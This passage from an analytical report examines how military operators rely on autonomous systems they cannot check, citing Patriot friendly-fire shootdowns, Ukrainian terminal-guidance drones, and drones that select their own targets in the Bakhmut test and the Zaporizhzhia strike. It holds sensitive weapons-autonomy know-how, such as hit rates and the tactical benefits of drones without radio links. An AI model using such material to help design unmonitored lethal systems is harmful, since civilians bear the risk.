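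Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose Experimental Operations Unit works out how to use the aircraft, said on the same panel that managing them currently takes a lot of mental effort, which he expects to fall as the software improves. He described a pilot sending commands from a tablet and receiving feedback on whether the aircraft is doing what she ordered. That feedback can show her that the aircraft misinterpreted a command, but it would not show her that it had mistaken a lorry for a launcher.

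Two of the programme's plans could make it harder to rely on experience. Jensen hopes that a pilot will eventually be able to complain about the software's behaviour after a flight and find a corrected version loaded the next morning. Helfrich reported that one aircraft had already switched between two companies' mission software mid-flight. Each software change makes earlier runs weaker evidence of how the aircraft will behave, and a pilot who has stopped looking at the details may not notice a new fault. Jensen also expects dozens of people to interact with a single aircraft in a day. Someone who takes over halfway through has not seen what it did earlier, so she may need a status display more than the person who launched it does.

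Pilots also want to question the machine after a flight. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a US Navy tactics instructor stresses the value of asking a wingman why he did something. Jensen said that having software engineers search through code would not work in a pilots' debriefing. He would like a language model to explain what the aircraft did and why. This would provide the auditability that the Defense Science Board asked for only if the explanation matched the logged causes of the behaviour.

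Operators from Jensen's unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, later controlled every sortie of the prototype YFQ-44A in a spring 2026 exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The account covers the procedures for deploying and supporting the aircraft, but doesn't report how much operators left to the software or how often they overrode it.

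In July, the U.S. Air Force (2026) announced a second exercise, held at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the service's independent test centre observed the exercise and that its commander wants to use such exercises to collect data for fielding decisions. Records of when operators took back a task and what they could see at that moment would be especially useful.

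### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 US Army trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, with 12 soldiers from one platoon. Four of them crewed two modified armoured vehicles. The other eight formed four crews, who controlled armed robotic combat vehicles from inside the armoured vehicles. The soldiers trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles before a live-fire gunnery exercise.

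Evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, based on how quickly the crew dealt with the targets, and a crew needed 70 to qualify. Two crews qualified in all seven reported engagements, one in six, and the least experienced crew in three. That crew was slow both to identify targets and to destroy them.

Most crews could fight with the robots, but they did many tasks by hand even after substantial training. Trust was also low in the questionnaires, particularly among the operators.

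| What the robotic vehicle crews rated | Scale | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in cameras and other awareness systems | 0–100 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Vehicle is safe | 1–7 | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Vehicle is trustworthy | 1–7 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Vehicle's autonomous capability | 1–7 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

These averages come from very few answers. The operators' figures for the vehicle are consistent with only seven responses. For autonomous capability, the average and spread imply that six operators gave the lowest possible score and one gave a 4. The direction is clear enough for this group, but one more high score would have changed the averages a lot.

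In reviews after the exercises, soldiers said they were unsure how reliable the systems were. Brewer and colleagues think a lack of transparency when something went wrong may have contributed. A robot that stops without explanation might have detected an obstacle, lost its radio link or suffered a software fault, and its crew would need to respond differently to each. Technical problems with the displays also reduced the crews' awareness of their surroundings. Crews inside another vehicle check the robot mainly through cameras and displays, so these problems made their checks unreliable.

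The trial supports the claim that operators need to see what a system is doing before they hand over functions. But the robots were also limited to a low speed in autonomous mode for safety, and that alone could explain why crews in a timed exercise drove by hand. All the crews had the same equipment, so the trial can't separate the effects of poor displays, low speed and unreliable machinery.

The gunners considered the autonomous driving function problematic although they had not used it themselves. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up this opinion from the operators. An operator's bad experience with a function could therefore lead people who have never used it to delegate less, just as a successful video may have raised trust among pilots who had never flown with the collision system.

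Later Army research had similar trouble with immature hardware. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events in which 114 soldiers used or discussed armed drones and four-legged robots. One live exercise ended when all three drones broke. In another, a robot malfunctioned after only four of six soldiers had completed a round of practice with its weapon. A soldier who distrusts such a machine is probably right, and checking it while it operates would mostly confirm her opinion.

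The team also tried to write a trust questionnaire suited to combat, which compared the machine to a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire. In a statistical analysis, the questions did not group together as a measure of trust should, and some questions asked about two things at once. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly. They also measured how much soldiers relied on the weapons in a virtual environment. Those results could be more informative, but the team had not yet published them.

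### Officers' views on human control

Senior officers help decide what operators may delegate. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios about a hypothetical AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the rules governing its use, so that each feature's effect on trust could be estimated separately.

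On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. Trust was also lower for manually operated systems than for shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Precision had an effect of similar size, with trust averaging 0.70 at the highest level and 0.59 at the lowest. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest.

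Officers were particularly wary of full autonomy in strikes. One wrote that without a human to hold accountable, a strike system should be more than 95% accurate. Testers could establish that accuracy before the mission, so the officer wanted advance assurance as well as human accountability.

The survey didn't ask whether a supervisor could tell if the system was working. A system can share control with a human who has no useful information about it, or no time to use that information. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe technologies used for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection, so the results seem more informative about the battlefield. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he says the survey produced nearly 100 usable responses from a sample that doesn't represent the US military as a whole. A follow-up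 with nearly 500 officer cadets found that they trusted such technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

Officers elsewhere also want a human involved. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The students strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed "on the loop", supervising the system and able to intervene. Their answers show a condition for permitting AI, but not how much they would hand over if they were supervising it themselves, or what they would need to see.

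Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they don't trust. An operator may therefore get permission to use a robotic wingman from a commander who doesn't trust it.

### From stated preferences to combat

Interviews about unfamiliar systems are good at revealing problems that engineers have missed. For example, an engineer who had never flown a fighter might not think of a pilot closing in to inspect a damaged aircraft. Interviews are less good at showing how much each problem matters, because people have to imagine the experience. The pilots who put workload first had never led an autonomous wingman, and once the prototype pilots had practised, they changed their minds about what they needed to see.

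General attitudes to technology may not help much either. The researchers who interviewed the F-16 and F-22 pilots thought fighter pilots might be unusually sceptical of new technology. But in Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator experiment, pilots reported more general trust in technology than novices did (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). The pilots were 17 years older on average, so the difference may have had little to do with flying.

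Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) re-analyses data from earlier flight tests to trace how trust developed among the people involved. On some flights, a safety pilot on board could switch the autopilot on or off. Flight data can show when a pilot does this, but not whether she does it out of distrust or because the test plan requires it.

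Danger could make operators either less or more willing to rely on machines. *Trust but Verify* describes a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that the people who direct air support from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at West Point set out to test whether the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty advice from AI. The task was hypothetical, so the researchers could only describe those pressures to the cadets who took part.

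Pilots may also choose differently in combat than in interviews, because rejecting the robotic wingman may mean sending a human one instead. Pilots in the 2017 interviews saw the machine's main benefits in dangerous jobs, such as attacking heavily defended targets or jamming missile batteries. A pilot who rejects it in an interview because it has no human decision maker on board might still choose it for one of these jobs, even with no way to check what it was doing.

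## Reports from combat where operators could not check the system

Some operators have had to rely on a machine in combat with little or no way of checking it. Military inquiries examined several such cases from 2003 because the crews had fired at their own side. Reports from Ukraine are more recent and more directly relevant to delegation, but many come from manufacturers or one of the two armies.

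### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer classifies whatever its radar tracks. According to *Patriot System Performance*, by a Defense Science Board task force (2005), the main job of Patriot crews during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They were not assigned to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

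In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, a symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

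The computer already counted the lack of an IFF reply among the signs of a hostile missile, so the IFF query gave the battery's crew little independent evidence that the symbol was correct. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it had lost power, and the aircraft's crew didn't know. The battery could not send a second type of query because nobody had loaded the simpler codes it used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from answering either type of query.

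Other units might have recognised the Tornado, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would have made them more likely to identify the aircraft as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

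They could also have waited. The Tornado was about to change its flight path, and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. But if the symbol had been right, they could have been killed while waiting, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command's investigation focused more on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it found the failed IFF led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew had followed existing rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered them too weak. It also blamed the computer's classification criteria, which the Tornado happened to fit as it came in to land. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have.

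### The F/A-18 and the F-16

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18C back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how the system's design and training affected its crews.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes the published summary of the investigation. Two batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, whose staff believed they had to launch quickly. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and classification software, so the same flight path could have misled both, which makes the second report weaker confirmation of the first than it seems. The summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft.

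Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, and that the command decided against disciplinary action.

In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The pilot knew that a radar was tracking the aircraft, but not whose radar it was. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy one. Nobody was hurt.

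### Why the Patriot crews were misled, and what changed

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot crews mistakenly fired on only about one sortie in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles. A similar imbalance caused the false alarms in the pilot's search. Crews therefore had far more reason to doubt a missile symbol than the system's low error rate would suggest.

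The Army had some warning of this. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. Lee and See's review found that people can cope with a fault they know about in advance. Telling these crews before the minute began that aircraft on certain flight paths could appear as missiles might have helped them as much as another instrument.

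According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot crews' training had also focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them through routine drills. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

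Hawley traces the crews' trust to Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot's reputation survived at least one serious failure in that war, when a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not track or intercept a Scud. A government audit, reproduced in part by the AI Incident Database, found that the cause was a software error that grew the longer the system ran.

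After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended more "operator involvement and control", supported by changes to software, displays and training. The Army Research Laboratory reached a similar conclusion and urged the Army to develop more expert crews. The Army then ran an operational test of new Patriot software intended to correct many of the problems from Iraq.

More control over firing would not have been enough by itself. A crew with full manual control might well have fired too if it had seen the same symbol, received no reply to the same query and had the same minute to decide. The British changes dealt more directly with the failed identification. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of IFF failure. Pilots already had procedures for flying with a failed IFF,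 but the Tornado's crew could not use them because they didn't know their IFF had failed.

These cases count against the idea that operators who cannot check a system well will rely on it less. The crews had little ability to check the computer but followed it anyway, because refusing could have been fatal and their training encouraged them to trust it. The Army had already made the larger decision about how much to hand over when it adopted largely automatic operating procedures. The board thought such procedures would be needed under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missile engagements in 30 days.

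### USS Gettysburg in 2024

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes a US Navy investigation, released in December 2025, into the same kind of mistake at sea. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an aircraft, whose crew survived, and another narrowly missed the second aircraft.

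Under Navy procedure, anyone who suspects friendly fire can broadcast the code word "Bittersweet" to stop the attack. But according to Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, by the time commanders saw what was about to happen, it was too late for the call to help. An F/A-18 pilot preparing to land on the carrier saw a missile rise from the sea, then turn toward his aircraft. He saw that something had gone wrong before the ship's commanders could correct it, but by then he could only try to save himself and his crewmate.

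### Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian pilots steer small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones by watching live video from an onboard camera. Russian jammers can cut the radio link as the drone approaches its target, and the pilot then loses both the video and control of the drone.

Terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, lets a drone finish an attack by itself. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, apparently from late 2025, explains that the pilot selects a target on the screen, such as a bunker or a vehicle, while the video is still clear. Software then tracks the target and keeps the drone pointed at it, even after the link fails.

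The pilot therefore checks the target before the hardest part of the flight and can't check afterwards whether the software is still following the right object. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the target, a drone travelling at 25 m/s flies unwatched for 12 seconds. If the link fails a kilometre away, that rises to 40 seconds, in which a lorry moving at 10 m/s could travel 400 metres. If an ambulance parks beside the target during that time, the pilot can't see it or steer the drone away.

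Many pilots still use it. The most detailed figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It covers the war up to about the end of 2024. According to the report, autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

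| Reported measure | Without autonomous navigation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful strikes | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Drones needed for each target | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |

The two rows agree fairly well. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a target takes 1/p drones on average, or five to ten of the old drones and 1.25 to 1.4 of the new ones. But the second row may have been calculated from the first, in which case it adds no evidence.

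Success is also loosely defined here, because Ukrainian forces expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a particular point on the target. The two types of drone were not assigned at random either. If better units got the new drones first, or saved them for easier targets, part of the improvement came from the units or the targets rather than the drones.

A manufacturer gives similar numbers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, sells vision modules for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his products. He called the results preliminary, and he has a commercial interest in them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the same newspaper that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

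In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine built that year. By late 2025, the Kyiv Independent described AI as fairly standard on FPV drones, mostly for last-mile targeting. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that in March 2026 soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described a more capable drone, the Bumblebee, which can recognise a target, lock on and strike it under jamming, with or without a pilot.

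Most known problems involve losing the target. Simple software follows a patch of pixels, so it may lose a vehicle that drives into shadow or a soldier who walks under trees. CSIS also lists bad weather, fast targets and camouflage as problems. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, warned in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes. According to Bondar, the software can tell a tank from a person but cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. This matters less when a pilot has picked the target, but would matter a great deal if the drone lost that target and locked on to something else nearby.

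Terminal guidance spread because steering by hand was failing. Jamming can make delegation more attractive even while it removes the check, as the expected-value model predicts. Failures also seem to have done little harm. Suppose a brigade launches 1,000 drones, of which 150 would hit if steered by hand and 750 would hit with terminal guidance. If the guidance sent one drone into friendly troops that a pilot would have avoided, steering by hand would be better only if the brigade counted that accident as worse than losing 600 hits. In most of the 250 failures, the brigade would probably lose only a cheap drone.

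Pilots may also be delegating less than the word "autonomous" suggests. They hand over the steering, which they can no longer do well, but still choose the target themselves, which the software can't yet do reliably. Brigades' flight logs could show whether pilots use the guidance because they trust it or only because they need it. If they use it just as often on days without jamming, when they could watch and steer all the way, need is not the main reason.

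A demonstration in western Ukraine gives a small hint about what operators do when they can intervene. Shield AI and its Ukrainian partner Iron Belly sent an attack drone to find a parked car from pictures that another drone had taken. Light rain blurred its camera, and it wandered off course for about 20 minutes. The operators could see the fault but did not intervene, and the drone eventually found the car. However, it was flying over a training field, where a wrong turn would have hurt nobody, and the operators may also have wanted to show that it could recover by itself.

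### Ten drones near Bakhmut

A person chooses the target when a drone uses terminal guidance, but in a Ukrainian test around mid-2024, the drones reportedly chose their own targets. The story became public in June 2026, when the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the test to New Scientist.

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays Kokhanovskyy's account. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a mode that let them search for targets and attack without a person's approval. The drones had no radio link. "You cannot see the video, nothing," Kokhanovskyy said. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

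This is battle damage assessment, and here it was the only check on what the drones had done. Dead soldiers and a damaged truck suggest that at least some of the drones found military targets. But many other weapons were in use on the front near Chasiv Yar, so the bodies alone don't prove that the drones killed the soldiers. They also don't show what the rest of the ten drones attacked, or whether any of them passed over a target without recognising it.

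The main safeguard was presumably the choice of place. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they saw, so whoever launched them had to be confident that only enemies were there. Operators could not check the drones after launch, so this safeguard worked only as long as nobody else entered the area.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The many articles about it mostly repeat one man's account, so they don't corroborate each other. His company works in this field, and a story about drones that kill everything they see is good publicity with some customers.

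New Scientist treats the test as a one-off. The reports don't establish that commanders gave up the method because they could not see what the drones were doing. Another possible reason is that Ukraine restricts autonomous targeting. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, and says officials were discussing with companies whether to loosen it. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage, which can't be literally true when terminal guidance is so common. The rule probably concerns who chooses the target. Commanders might also have found that ten drones were too many to use on two soldiers and a truck, or that the software could not tell their own troops from Russians.

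Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In August, the New York Times reported that the drone had been choosing its own target. Its sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

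The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. Investigators believe its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks would pick the exact point to hit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way in, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

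The investigators based this view on several findings, which don't all support it equally. The drones in the attack carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them at the end. It is much weaker evidence of who chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either.

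Investigators also found small Nvidia computers on board. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says Nvidia confirmed that photographs showed its Jetson Orin module, which costs a few hundred dollars and is designed for robots and computer vision. The module held pictures of the terrain. A drone can compare such pictures with its camera's view to stay on course without satellite navigation, so a drone with a fixed target could have used these too.

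The strongest evidence is the unencrypted code, which the experts said showed the kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need such a list.

Five days before the strike, InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna, had already attacked a Ukrainian site. He had seen the same arrangement on an earlier Russian drone, the V2U.

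Some doubt remains about whether the drone that killed the three people chose its own target. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, and Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of this one. Code that enables a drone to pick out a propane tank also doesn't prove that this drone had done so before it hit the wall. It might still have been following its programmed course. LB.ua states without qualification that the drone chose its target independently, which goes slightly further than the evidence.

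If the investigators are right, people died because the drone failed to avoid a building, not because it misidentified its target, so a check on the recognition software would not have prevented the deaths. A collision monitor might have, but the drone would then have flown on to attack a petrol station in a city. The operators had already accepted that danger to civilians when they chose where to send the drone.

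The missing radio link may also have helped the attackers, because defenders had no link to jam and a drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect. Sending video back would have let the operators check the drone, but it would have removed both advantages. Directive 3000.09 requires transparent feedback on a weapon's status, but an attacker facing good electronic defences has a strong reason to do without that feedback.

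### Comparing the cases

| Case | Live feedback | Time to intervene | Alternative to relying on the machine | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | About a minute | Wait, and risk a missile strike | Wreckage, flight recorder and witnesses |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reports from two batteries | Short | Hold fire, and risk a missile strike | Military investigation |
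| Terminal guidance | Video until the link fails | Until the link fails | Steer by hand, with 10–20% success | Only if something films the result |
| Ten drones, about 2024 | None | None after launch | Drones with pilots, which the enemy can jam | Piloted drones, some time later |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | None, as far as investigators can tell | None after launch | Drones with pilots, which the enemy can jam and detect | The victims' side examined wreckage and code |

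Live feedback is a poor predictor of where people relied on the machine. They relied on it with misleading feedback in 2003, with partial feedback in terminal guidance and with none in the last two cases. Their alternatives are a better predictor, because in each case doing without the machine meant either accepting a serious danger or using a method that the enemy could disrupt.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because when officers refused to use a drone they couldn't watch, there would have been no strike or wreckage for the news to report. A fair comparison would include these officers. There may be many of them, and a better way to check the drone might change what they do.

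The sources are also biased in different ways. Inquiries into friendly fire follow a disaster, so they examine the machine when it performed worst, and the nine engagements of real missiles in 2003 got far less attention. Drone makers prefer to talk about successes. Ukrainian officials have good reason to publicise a Russian weapon that kills civilians and little reason to discuss mistakes by their own weapons.

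Confirming what a drone targeted may become harder. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that when a drone flies under jamming, it is impossible to verify what it detected or targeted, even after the strike. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception because the Russian developers had left their code readable. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies encrypt their code to stop Russia from copying it. If Russian developers do the same, investigators at the next strike may find a camera, a computer and no antenna, but be unable to tell what the drone was searching for.
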